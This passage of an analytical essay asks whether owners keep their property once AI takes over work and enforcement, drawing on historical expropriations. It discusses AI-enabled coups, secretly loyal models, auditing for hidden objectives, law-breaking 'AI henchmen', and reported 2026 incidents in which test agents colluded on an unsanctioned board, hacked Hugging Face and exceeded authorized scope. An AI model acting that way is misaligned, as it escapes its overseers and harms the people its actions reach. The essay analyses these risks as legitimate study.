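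Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts of gradual decline leave out this kind of conflict. He objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* every feedback loop makes matters worse and society moves toward disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to react to the prospect of advanced AI as well as to its effects, through political movements, countermovements and possibly major conflict. Such a reaction could matter a great deal to owners, because people who see the danger early can organize while employers still need their labor. It would matter less if each step seemed harmless or profitable until strikes had lost their force.

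*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes what such steps might look like. Before people have to compete with independent AIs, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive, they could win even if their work drifts away from what people on their own would have valued, and a growing share of important work would then drift too. Because every team would have a human member, there might be no obvious moment to object.

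Some legal scholars still expect politics to be enough to protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AIs act through companies with human owners. It considers the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment, and admits that "rampant inequality" could follow. For other kinds of disempowerment, it relies on political remedies, because humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer as long as governments have to do what voters tell them, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that would last.

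### Does a smaller share matter?

Millidge himself doesn't think losing relative power would necessarily make people's lives worse. He notes that a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago, thanks to modern medicine and easy travel. He also expects human political power to outlast human economic power for a while, and welfare states to keep handing out some of the gains. Many people would gladly accept 6% of the world's wealth if it made them 58 times richer. A smaller share might even be safer, because robbers would have less to gain.

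People whose wealth grows more slowly than total wealth could end up with less of the things whose supply can't grow. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people would struggle to afford necessities even though entertainment and medicine were cheap. With a 50% leak, people's wealth grows by only half each time total wealth doubles. After ten doublings, total wealth has grown about 1,000 times and people's wealth 58 times. If the price of land kept pace with total wealth, people could afford only about one eighteenth as much land as before.

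Owning their land helps the couple, but they also pay tax on it. Suppose the land accounts for $100,000 of their house's value. Its price would rise to about $100 million, and a 1% tax would come to about $1 million a year, while their fund would have grown to $5.8 million even if they had never sold a unit. If they sold the house, they could buy vast amounts of anything machines can make, but they would have to find somewhere to live in the same market.

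At that point, the couple would most need a way to get the tax changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but lose meaningful influence, and it counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. By this standard, handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. Davidson argues that it could be a great improvement if the AI served people well, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. The couple could let an AI run their fund, and even their county, as long as they and their neighbors could still dismiss it when the bill for $1 million arrived.

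## Who controls enforcement when machines do it

The couple and their neighbors could dismiss an AI that ran their county only if somebody cut off its access to the tax records and the police robots. People do such jobs now, and they sometimes refuse. Much of the disagreement between the four views is about who would do these jobs after automation. If every order went to machines that obeyed one person, titles would last only as long as they suited him. But owners might be safer than they have ever been with human police if the machines refused unlawful orders.

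### Soldiers, police and clerks

Soon after the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd in November 1917, they found out how much a government depends on clerks. They needed cash, but the officials of the State Bank did not accept them as Russia's lawful government and would not hand it over. As the historian Richard Pipes recounts in *The Russian Revolution* (1990), Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, who was in charge of finance, arrived with armed men and demanded 10 million rubles. The officials refused, and refused again a few days later when he threatened them with the loss of their jobs and pensions. After the clerks had held out for about ten days, armed men made them open the vault and took 5 million rubles.

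They failed because the armed men obeyed orders, but a soldier's refusal can also fail. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers led the troops in, and the troops killed at least several hundred people. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

A ruler is in danger when many people refuse to obey at the same time. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers and police stopped obeying orders. Chenoweth and Stephan think such disobedience helps explain the success of nonviolent campaigns,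 which attract more people from more walks of life, so soldiers are more likely to have relatives among the protesters.

Soldiers also abandon governments they already expect to fall, so the figures can't show how many governments fell because of defections. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that only about a third had succeeded since 2010. Even so, a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd takes a risk he would not face with machines.

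Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 30% chance of refusing an order to carry out a massacre. If they decide independently, about 300 will refuse, and their commander can't tell beforehand which ones. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one AI model replace them, with a 30% chance that the model's training makes it refuse such orders. Either all 1,000 machines refuse or none does. The commander can find out which by giving the order in a simulation, and if the model refuses, he can retrain it or buy another. Real soldiers watch one another, so their decisions are less independent than this, but a commander still can't test in advance whether they would obey and then change the consciences of those who wouldn't.

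### Claims that exist only as records

Canceling a financial claim takes far fewer people than sending deputies to remove the couple from their house, because it only requires changing a record.

In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to end a blockade by truck drivers and their supporters. Banks froze about 280 accounts, which held around C$8 million, without a court order. They soon released the money, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government had lacked sufficient grounds to use those powers. In March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator ordered Credit Suisse, a failing bank, to write off bonds with a face value of about 16 billion francs. The bondholders lost their whole investment over a weekend, while the shareholders, who normally lose first, still got something. In October 2025 a Swiss court found the order unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

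The bank employees in both cases did as the government told them. The objections came later, from judges, whom automation could also replace.

The largest frozen claim belongs to a state. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments blocked roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. At the end of 2025 about €210 billion of this was in the European Union, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Russia still legally owns the reserves but can't sell, move or spend them. Since 2024 the EU has also given Ukraine most of the profit Euroclear makes by investing the accumulated cash. Until December 2025, every member state had to agree to renew the freeze every six months or it would lapse. The EU then used emergency economic powers, which don't require unanimity, to ban transfers back to Russia indefinitely.

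That month EU leaders also considered using the cash to fund a loan to Ukraine. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, objected that his country might have to pay if Russia won in court or retaliated. The leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, but kept the right to use the reserves for repayment later.

Russia could make such threats believable. Euroclear's clients had about €16 billion in Russia, within reach of Russian courts, and European companies still owned factories there. Russia's central bank also sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 18 trillion rubles. Other governments with reserves in euros were watching how the EU treated Russia's reserves. In terms of the enforcer's inequality, resistance and lost trust were enough to keep the EU from spending the principal, but not enough to make it give the money back.

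The couple have none of this. If someone froze their $100,000, no foreign government would move its reserves in response, and they have no courts of their own to seize anything in return. They would have to persuade a judge, and the judge would need some way to make the broker comply.

### How a small group could gain sole control

Tom Davidson doubts that AI would leave all humans powerless, but he takes the danger of a few humans gaining all the power much more seriously. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who wanted to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace them.

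The simplest way to take control of enforcement is to do it openly. The head of a government, an army or a company could replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law or the institution. Each purchase might look like ordinary modernization. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which makes it hard for anyone to command them all. If they all bought their robots from three companies, whoever controlled those companies' software updates might be able to command every agency's robots, even though the sheriffs would still be in office.

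A system could also be secretly loyal to whoever influenced its training while appearing to serve the whole army. The army that bought it would have no obvious reason to suspect this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that such a loyalty could spread, because AI systems will increasingly help build their successors and could pass it on.

In a third case, the AI would have no unusual loyalty, but only a few people could use it. If executives or officials kept the most capable systems to themselves, they could plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than the courts, legislators and rivals who might stop them. A large enough lead would amount to decisive AI.

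Their remedies would restore other people's ability to object. Companies and governments would agree on rules for what their AI may do, and several independent parties would have access to the best systems. Outsiders would test models for hidden loyalties, and armies would buy AI from more than one developer. These measures are much easier to adopt before anyone has a large lead in AI, because afterwards the leader would have to consent.

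### Machines that refuse

Some lawyers hope AI agents can be designed to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of agent that are loyal to whoever employs them. A law-following agent serves its employer only within the law, while an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves its employer and the risk of getting caught is small enough. The paper compares the henchman to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who cares about the law only for the consequences he might face.

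They want the most dangerous jobs, such as those in armies, police forces and prisons, to be open only to AI agents that follow the law. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator currently needs a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce", both inside and outside government. With a staff of AI henchmen, he would no longer need those people. Resistance by workers would also hurt him less if the economy no longer depended on them.

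AI henchmen could be dangerous even under an ordinary government. In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The AI is not a legal person, the staff it deceived did not knowingly do wrong, and in some states the government is immune. A retiree whose pension an AI had unlawfully cancelled could face the same problem.

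Earlier writers mostly imagined translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary because current models can already read statutes and court decisions with some reliability. They propose that the law give AI agents duties but not rights. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that before a government gives an agent any power, it should check that the agent will obey the law even when its superiors tell it not to. Courts could also set aside government orders that came from AI henchmen, meaning agents that would break the law for their superiors, and chips could be designed to run only certified agents.

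Law-following AI could protect owners better than human officials do. Most soldiers and clerks who receive an unlawful order carry it out, but a reliable machine and all its copies would refuse every time. The proposal is still at an early stage, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls such AI only "plausibly desirable". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal basis separately from the technical feasibility. The technical side looks harder, because an agent might obey the law in every test and then break it once nobody was watching closely.

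O'Keefe and colleagues agree that existing training methods can't guarantee obedience to the law, and they leave open how an agent should decide what the law requires. The agent could predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore the chance of its employer bribing the judge. Many rules that bind a president never come before a court. A president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and it is unclear whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to reject that interpretation.

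If a single district judge could change how every agent in the country interpreted the law, she and anyone able to pressure her would become extremely powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. A panel would help, but law-following machines would still shift much of the power to command soldiers and police to whoever made the final decision about what the law meant.

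### What the developers have promised

Two leading developers have published rules that partly match the proposal. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic writes there that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that it wants Claude's refusal to be a similar check. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also includes helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy in a short list of things Claude must never do.

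OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to act illegally. OpenAI also says it won't allow people to use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. But it tells the models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. A critic in the discussion under *On Owning Galaxies* thinks this instruction contradicts the hope that AI will uphold property rights.

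The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a deputy who refuses to carry out an illegal eviction isn't taking the law into his own hands. If every machine that could evict the couple refused, they would keep their house, even if none reported the order. Refusal would fail if the government could switch to a model with different rules. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that it trains some specialized models that don't fully fit the document. An army would probably want a specialized model. Both companies can also change their rules, since they wrote them.

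### When the law itself changes

A machine that followed the law perfectly would also carry out a lawful decision to take people's income away. Under the Supreme Court's ruling against Nestor, Congress can change or repeal the provisions behind a Social Security pension. If it ended the couple's pension, the agents at the Treasury would stop the payments on the date in the statute. The couple's house has stronger protection, but lawmakers could raise the property tax until the couple had to sell.

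Human officials sometimes refuse lawful orders too. When Tom Dart stopped foreclosure evictions in Cook County, he was refusing to carry out court orders. A law-following machine would have had much less room to protect tenants who had paid their rent. The clerks in Petrograd are a harder case because they refused on the ground that the new government had no lawful authority. A machine in their place would have had to decide whose law to follow, a question over which Russians soon fought a civil war.

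Anthropic's constitution notes that laws can change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely. In that case, Claude may consider what checks and balances are meant to prevent, such as officials escaping accountability or overriding individual rights, even if the law no longer requires those checks. This could protect owners if a parliament abolished elections and then began confiscating its opponents' savings. But an AI that decides which laws are legitimate is exercising power of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law as a standard partly because elected legislators write it in a democracy, while the people who choose an AI's values are unelected.

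The global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose would lawfully take wealth from owners, and people without property might depend on it to eat. A machine that blocked every measure like this would protect the couple's fund at the expense of people who had no fund. If machines are to carry out a fair tax but resist a tyrant's confiscation, someone has to draw the line between them, and the legal line won't always be in the right place. Owners would have to rely on their political influence against a lawful majority, as they do now.

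### Could a company head redirect an AI unnoticed?

Good rules don't protect people if one person can secretly replace them. In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander defends the view that property would survive, and argues that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could not simply tell its AI to obey him. The AI's rules don't require it to, and any change would have to get past the alignment team (the staff who train the AI to follow its rules), the shareholders and the government. Alexander says Altman could try to change the rules secretly with the alignment team's help, but he would be risking prison when he could have a trillion dollars legally.

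One critic replied that Stalin took control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing people loyal to him, and that a company head has at least as much say over who gets the important jobs. The company head wouldn't have to deceive everyone, because many employees would go along if given an innocent explanation. He could also design the board that was supposed to restrain him. The critic thought the trillion dollars was nothing compared with ruling everything.

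Alexander answered that Altman had not even managed to stop his employees from leaving, criticizing him and founding competitors. Altman would have to replace the alignment team with loyal, extremely competent people, since a mistake could destroy him along with everyone else. They would need months to retrain every important model, without a colleague asking questions or telling the government. Alexander compared the plan to a hospital director getting his staff to poison the 1% of patients he disliked. The company would also need a lead so large that no rival or country could respond. Altman would have to keep the team quiet for years if he started early, but the government would be watching him closely if he waited.

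Other commenters found gaps in this. One suggested that the head could arrange a series of steps that each looked harmless, such as keeping the authority to approve new versions of the rules, and combine them only at the last moment. Another doubted that it would be a crime for the head to secretly change the rules in his own favor. Someone suggested in reply that it might count as conspiracy to commit treason and, if not, would at least bring a fine under California's AI safety law.

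Alexander is more convincing about companies as they are now. His case depends on many people having to cooperate or keep quiet, and fewer will have to if AI takes over the work of training AI. He mentions this possibility but thinks it requires implausible assumptions about who would have permission to do what. But permissions are easier to change than employees' consciences, and a company head usually decides who gets them.

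Even if no one person could secretly take control of the machines, a group might do so openly. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has one ending in which a committee of five to ten technology executives and as many government officials controls superintelligent AI. All of them must approve any change to the AI's rules, and each can read the others' exchanges with it, so nobody can plot against the rest. Money and shares keep their value, and many investors become billionaires, but they all rank below the few people who control the AI. The couple's fund might do very well there, but only with the permission of about 15 people who check one another and don't have to answer to anyone else.

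Whether colleagues or outsiders would notice a secret loyalty is partly a technical question. In a similar test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model as a customer does, failed. A police force that rents its AI from a developer would be in much the same position as the fourth team. The other three succeeded with a model that was far less capable than those of 2026 and had no company head helping to hide its aim.

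### What happened in 2026

Alexander also assumes that AI will do what its rules require, and two events in 2026 count against that. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the attack in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The report found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack.

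According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company realized that its agents were probably responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Alexander's argument depends on people inside a company noticing within months that someone is retraining its models. That is probably easier than watching hundreds of agents during a test, but the delay shows how little staff may know about what their systems are doing.

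The other event concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the release and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This partly supports Alexander, since employees found the problem before release and the company held the model back. But they were looking for a fault that the company's leaders also wanted to fix. A leader who had put a secret loyalty into the model would try to weaken the tests or hide the results from anyone who might object.

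Both cases show that AI systems can exceed their authority without anyone ordering it, though neither involved an attempt to take control of a country or anybody's savings. Owners can't yet count on machines to stay within the law, but a would-be dictator can't yet count on controlling them either. This unreliability may give owners some protection for now, though the protection would disappear if developers made machines reliably obedient before anyone had decided whom they should obey.

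Better tests could narrow the disagreement. Outside evaluators could test whether the systems used by police forces, courts and depositories obey realistic orders to take property unlawfully. The orders would have to come from every level of authority, up to the head of the company that built the system, and some should include a convincing but false legal opinion. The results would mean little if the system could detect the test. Other researchers could repeat the search for hidden aims with the newest models and check whether a customer's own auditors can find a loyalty that a developer has tried to conceal.

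The number of people who must agree before anyone can change the instructions of a country's police machines, or replace their software, matters just as much and is easier to find out. If one person can make the change alone, the couple keep their house only as long as that person leaves the settings as they are. When the change needs agreement from people at separate institutions, any of them can refuse an order to ignore the couple's deed.

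## How owners without power have fared

Many people have held titles to property that they couldn't defend against soldiers and officials. Those soldiers and officials could have refused their orders, but mostly didn't. Guive Assadi and his critics both cite such cases. Assadi thinks that conquerors have seldom taken everything, and that those who did usually acted against their own interests. His critics point to peoples who lost nearly all they had.

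The cases can be compared by whether the owners could resist, whether the stronger side needed their work, whether both sides lived under the same law, and whether any outside power cared what happened to them. Most of Assadi's examples come from a conversation, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, and historians would correct several of them.

### The Cherokee

In the late 1780s, American officials began urging the Cherokee, who lived in the southern Appalachians, to give up hunting and become farmers. Guive Assadi describes this policy, which President Thomas Jefferson continued, as a workable bargain because modern farmers might need only a tenth of the land, so the Cherokee could part with the rest and both sides would gain. He says Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, abandoned the bargain out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep white settlers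 off Cherokee land.

In February 1803, Jefferson presented the transfer of Indian land as good for everyone. In a letter, *To Benjamin Hawkins*, he predicted "a coincidence of interests" between Indians with land to spare and Americans who wanted it. Nine days later, in *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, a letter he called private, he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading houses, because they would then give up land to pay. He wrote that the Indians must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them." If a tribe went to war, he wanted to seize its whole country and drive it across the Mississippi.

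Assadi concedes that the land sales would have been "semi-coerced". But plans for removal also predated Jackson's presidency. In 1802 the federal government promised Georgia that it would end Indian land titles in the state, and Jefferson hoped to move the eastern tribes west.

The Cherokee did most of what American officials had asked. They set up courts, published a newspaper in their own script and, in 1827, adopted a written constitution. They also made selling national land punishable by death. According to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal*, the constitution further antagonized Georgians who wanted the Cherokee gone. The state's legislature declared Cherokee laws void and arranged to give the land to white Georgians by lottery. Georgia also barred Cherokees from testifying against whites in its courts.

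The Cherokee took Georgia to the US Supreme Court, which decided in 1831 that it had no jurisdiction. A year later the Court ruled in their favor in the case of two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, whom Georgia had sentenced to four years of hard labor for living on Cherokee land without a state license. As New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* recounts, the Court struck down Georgia's laws and held that the Cherokee Nation had a legitimate title to its territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision "has fell still born".

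Vladeck (2025) argues in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?* that President Jackson didn't defy the Supreme Court, as writers often claim, because the case was about a Georgia criminal law and the federal government wasn't a party to it. He also thinks Jackson almost certainly never said the famous line daring Chief Justice John Marshall to enforce his own decision. The missionaries accepted a pardon in January 1833, which left the Cherokee with a valid title and nobody to enforce it.

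In December 1835, about 500 Cherokee signed a treaty on behalf of a nation of 16,000. The treaty gave up 7 million acres for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma, according to *The Treaty of New Echota and the Trail of Tears* (North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, 2016). The cash came to about 71 cents an acre. The Cherokee government had not approved the treaty, and its principal chief, John Ross, gathered 16,000 signatures against it. The Senate ratified it by one vote. In 1838 the army rounded up the Cherokee and marched them west, and scholars estimate that 4,000 to 5,000 of them died.

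Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even for a selfish government, because other tribes learned that American promises were worthless and fought harder. The Seminole of Florida did fight removal from 1835 to 1842, in a war that cost the United States at least $30 million and killed about 1,500 of its soldiers. But the people who gained from taking Cherokee land were Georgia's lottery winners and the politicians they voted for, while the whole country paid for the wars. A seizure can hurt the stronger side as a whole and still go ahead if the people pushing for it don't bear the losses.

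The 1835 treaty also promised that the United States would honor the Cherokee's title to their new land, but that promise lasted about 60 years. In 1898, according to the National Archives' *Native American Heritage*, Congress provided for abolishing the governments of the Cherokee and four other tribes. A federal commission then divided their communal land among individual members. At the time, the Cherokee Nation had about 4.42 million acres, about 106 for each of its 41,700 enrolled citizens.

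Supporters of allotment, which gave each Indian family its own plot, said that private ownership would turn Indians into settled farmers. They also wanted to open Indian land to white settlers (Oklahoma Bar Journal, 2024). Once families could sell their plots, outsiders could acquire the land one owner at a time. Darrah's *A Silent History* describes corrupt officials, guardians who failed to protect the owners in their care, and speculators who pressed to end limits on sales. After prospectors found oil, some owners sold valuable mineral rights for pennies. According to KGOU, a 1947 law also removed protection from inherited land if the heir had less than one-half "Indian blood". Congress dropped that rule in 2018.

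The Cherokee Nation now oversees about 46,000 acres of protected land that belongs to individuals and about 67,000 acres of tribal land. Together, these make up 2.6% of the land the Nation had before allotment. Some Cherokee also own land on the same terms as any other Oklahoman, so the loss is somewhat smaller than 97.4%. The Department of the Interior estimates that allotment removed 90 million acres from tribal communities nationwide.

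Assadi is right that total expropriation is rare, and no single step took everything from the Cherokee. Each step left them with some land and a promise about the rest. In the last step, they lost land mostly through sales, debts and court orders, after they had come fully under American law.

### Nobles and princes who kept their incomes

Assadi's examples from Mexico and India are better. Tlaxcala, a small state east of the Aztec capital, fought the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés in 1519 and then joined him, and thousands of its soldiers helped him take the capital in 1521. Spain rewarded the Tlaxcalans by placing them directly under the Crown, so no Spanish settler could collect tribute from them, and by letting their own nobles govern locally. The historian Charles Gibson, in *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952), found that these privileges were real but incomplete. Spanish ranchers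 and farmers moved onto Tlaxcalan land despite royal promises to protect it.

Assadi's claim that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles is true of part of the family. Cortés hanged the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, in 1525. The next year he gave Cuauhtémoc's widow Isabel, a daughter of the earlier emperor Moctezuma, the right to collect tribute from the town of Tacuba. Other descendants of Moctezuma became counts in Spain, and Mexican governments paid pensions to some of the family until the 1930s.

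Most of the Aztecs' former subjects did far worse. Gibson estimated that the native population of the Valley of Mexico fell from about 1.5 million in 1519 to about 70,000 by the middle of the seventeenth century, mainly because of disease. As villages emptied, native nobles lost the tribute they lived on and Spaniards took over much of the land. The nobles had kept their position because the Spanish were too few to collect tribute and organize labor themselves, so the nobles became less useful as the native population shrank.

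Britain similarly learned to value India's princes. Until 1857 it kept annexing their states, often on the grounds that a ruler had died without a natural heir. That year much of northern India rebelled. Some dispossessed rulers joined the rebellion, but most of the remaining princes sided with Britain or stayed neutral. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights. When India became independent in 1947, more than 500 princes still ruled about two fifths of the subcontinent.

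Indian troops took control of Hyderabad, the richest of these states, in September 1948, but its ruler, the Nizam, kept palaces, jewels and a yearly income of 5 million rupees from the state. He also stayed on as ceremonial head until 1956. Assadi writes that Hyderabad's rulers lost their property only in 1948, but the Nizam lost much less than this suggests.

India's constitution of 1950 guaranteed the princes tax-free payments, which the government had promised them in return for their states. By then the princes had no armies and nobody needed them to govern. In 1970 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi tried to cancel the payments by having the president withdraw recognition from the princes, but the Supreme Court overruled her. She won a large majority the following year and had the constitution amended to end the payments. The guarantee had outlasted the princes' bargaining power, but at almost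 22 years it was shorter than many retirements.

### The Aboriginal Tasmanians

Assadi calls the colonization of Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. When the British settled there in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. In the 1820s the settlers' sheep spread across the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. In the fighting that followed, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed at least several hundred Aboriginal people. Disease and the abduction of women reduced the Aboriginal population further. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent about 2,200 men in a long line across the settled districts to drive out the Aboriginal people who were left, but the men captured only two.

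George Augustus Robinson, who worked for Arthur, then persuaded about 200 survivors to leave. The government confined them on Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north coast, where most of them died. In 1847 officials moved the remaining 47 to a former convict station near Hobart. In the interview, Assadi calls Flinders Island "Baffin Island", which is in the Canadian Arctic.

Assadi writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds disputes this in *Fate of a Free People* (1995). He argues that the survivors left under an agreement with Robinson, who had promised them protection, and that they believed they could go home. Arthur later regretted that the colony had never made a treaty. A bargain was therefore possible, but the colonists had little reason to offer one, because they wanted the land and already had convicts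 from Britain to do the work.

Assadi also says that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", although he mentions a small population descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters. Many descendants reject this description. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. How many of them have Aboriginal Tasmanian ancestors is bitterly disputed, including among Aboriginal people there. Since 1995, about 160 years after its ancestors lost the whole island of Tasmania, the community has won back some land, including the site of the Flinders Island settlement.

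### Russian owners after 1917

Unlike the Tasmanians, Russia's property owners lived under the same law as everyone else, had large armies on their side in a civil war, and had foreign governments that cared about some of their losses. They still lost nearly everything the Bolsheviks could reach. In November 1917 the new government abolished private ownership of landed estates without compensation. It took over the banks in December, canceled the old state's debts in February 1918 and nationalized large industry that June.

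More than a million French savers had bought Russian bonds. France, Britain, Japan and the United States sent troops to Russia, for various reasons, but none of them recovered the money. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a tiny part of what the bonds had once been worth.

Assadi blames the confiscations for the economic collapse, and says in the interview that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the economists Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimated in 2011 that national income had already fallen by roughly a fifth by 1917, and that by 1921 it was well under half its prewar level. The confiscations surely made the collapse worse, but nobody can say by how much, partly because they also helped cause the civil war.

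After production collapsed, Lenin retreated in 1921. With the cities starving, he let peasants sell their surplus grain and let small traders open shops. The old landowners got nothing back, since he needed nothing from them. The Red Army had by then taken on tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers because it needed their skills. A government that needs production has a reason to stop robbing producers, but that need gives it no reason to repay people who only owned property.

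### Pension savers in Argentina and Hungary

Two democratic governments have more recently taken over savings much like the retired couple's index fund. In October 2008 Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, proposed to nationalize the country's private pension funds, which held $25 billion to $30 billion for about 9.5 million people. Congress agreed within a month. The government promised members a public pension at least as good as the one they had expected. It also acquired the funds' shares in dozens of Argentine companies, including the voting rights.

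In Hungary, about 3 million people had private pension accounts, into which the law had directed part of their payroll contributions. In late 2010 Viktor Orbán's government announced that anyone who kept such an account would stop earning a state pension, even though their employer would still have to pay contributions to the state for them. People who wanted to keep their accounts had to say so in person by the end of January 2011. About 97% gave up their accounts, and the state received roughly $14 billion, which it used to reduce its debt and cover current spending. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about the change in 2013.

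These savers could vote, strike and sue, and both economies depended on their work. Yet few voters punished either government for replacing the savers' accounts. Fernández de Kirchner won reelection in 2011 with 54% of the vote, and Orbán's party kept its two-thirds majority in 2014. One likely reason is that both governments kept paying existing retirees and promised everyone else a public pension instead.

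The table sets these cases side by side.

| Owners | Could they resist? | Did the stronger side need them? | Shared law? | Outside help? | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | A little | No | Partly | No | New land, most of it later lost |
| Tlaxcalans | Yes | Yes | Yes, after 1521 | No | Self-government, much of their land |
| Princes under Britain | Somewhat | Yes | By treaty | No | Their states and revenues |
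| Princes after 1950 | No | No | Yes | No | Payments for 22 years, private wealth |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | For some years | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Russian owners | Yes, but they lost | Only for their skills | Yes, until 1917 | Yes, but it failed | Almost nothing |
| Pension savers | By voting and suing | Yes | Yes | Hardly | A promise of a state pension |

Usefulness to the stronger side fits the outcomes best. The Tlaxcalans and the princes under Britain kept the most, and the stronger side needed both. But the owners whom rulers needed could usually also cause trouble, so these cases don't show whether usefulness or the ability to cause trouble protected them. Assadi's theory is that the strong spare the weak to protect the property system they all use, but a shared law did less than this theory suggests. It protected the princes for a couple of decades and guaranteed the pension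 savers something in exchange. The Russians also had a shared law until the Bolsheviks replaced it.

### Retired and disabled people

The best evidence for optimism comes from retirees in rich democracies. The average income of people over 65 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is about 88% of the average for the whole population. Most of them keep their homes and savings until they die, even though the economy no longer needs their labor.

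Votes are part of the explanation. In the 2020 American election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped make older Americans politically active by giving them a steady income, free time and a benefit to defend. When politicians threatened the program, older people wrote to Congress in large numbers.

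But votes can't fully explain why states pay pensions, because dictatorships pay them too. In 2004, Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared public spending across countries and found that democracies spent about as much on pensions as nondemocracies with similar incomes and populations. If the state stopped paying pensions, many workers and soldiers would have to support their own parents. They also expect to grow old themselves, so they have selfish reasons to want the payments to continue.

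Disabled people of working age are a harder test because fewer of them vote and most voters don't expect to become disabled. Rich democracies still support them, but often on worse terms, which can include owning very little. Supplemental Security Income, an American program for poor people who are old or disabled, generally pays nothing to a single person with more than $2,000 in savings and other assets, apart from a home and a car. Congress hasn't raised that limit since 1989.

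Between January 1940 and August 1941, doctors and officials in Nazi Germany killed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers, people they had described as a burden on the nation. On August 3, 1941, Clemens von Galen, the bishop of Münster, attacked the killings in a sermon. He said that if the state could kill people because they were unproductive, everyone who grew old or came home from the war disabled would be in danger. Three weeks later Hitler stopped the gassings, but doctors continued to kill patients by starvation and drugs.

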